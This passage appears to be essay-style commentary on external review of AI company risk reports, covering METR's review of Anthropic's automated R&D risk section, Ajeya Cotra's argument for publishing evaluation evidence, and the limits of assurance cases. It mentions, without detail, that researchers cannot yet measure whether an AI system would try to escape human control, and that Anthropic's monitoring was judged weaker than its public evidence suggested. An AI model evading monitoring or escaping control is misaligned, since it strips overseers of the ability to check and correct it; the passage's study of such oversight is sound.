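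A reviewer's conclusions can change with better access. Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether it mattered.

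In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' safety claims are too general to confirm or refute cleanly and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

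Her proposal points to the main difference between a useful assurance case and a merely reassuring document. An assurance case moves the gap between what a machine can check and what people want to know into written claims, but does not close it. As with a world model, this helps much less when outsiders cannot test the claims or see the evidence. In the October review, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested because of examples the company had withheld from the public, so readers of the public version could not find this out themselves.
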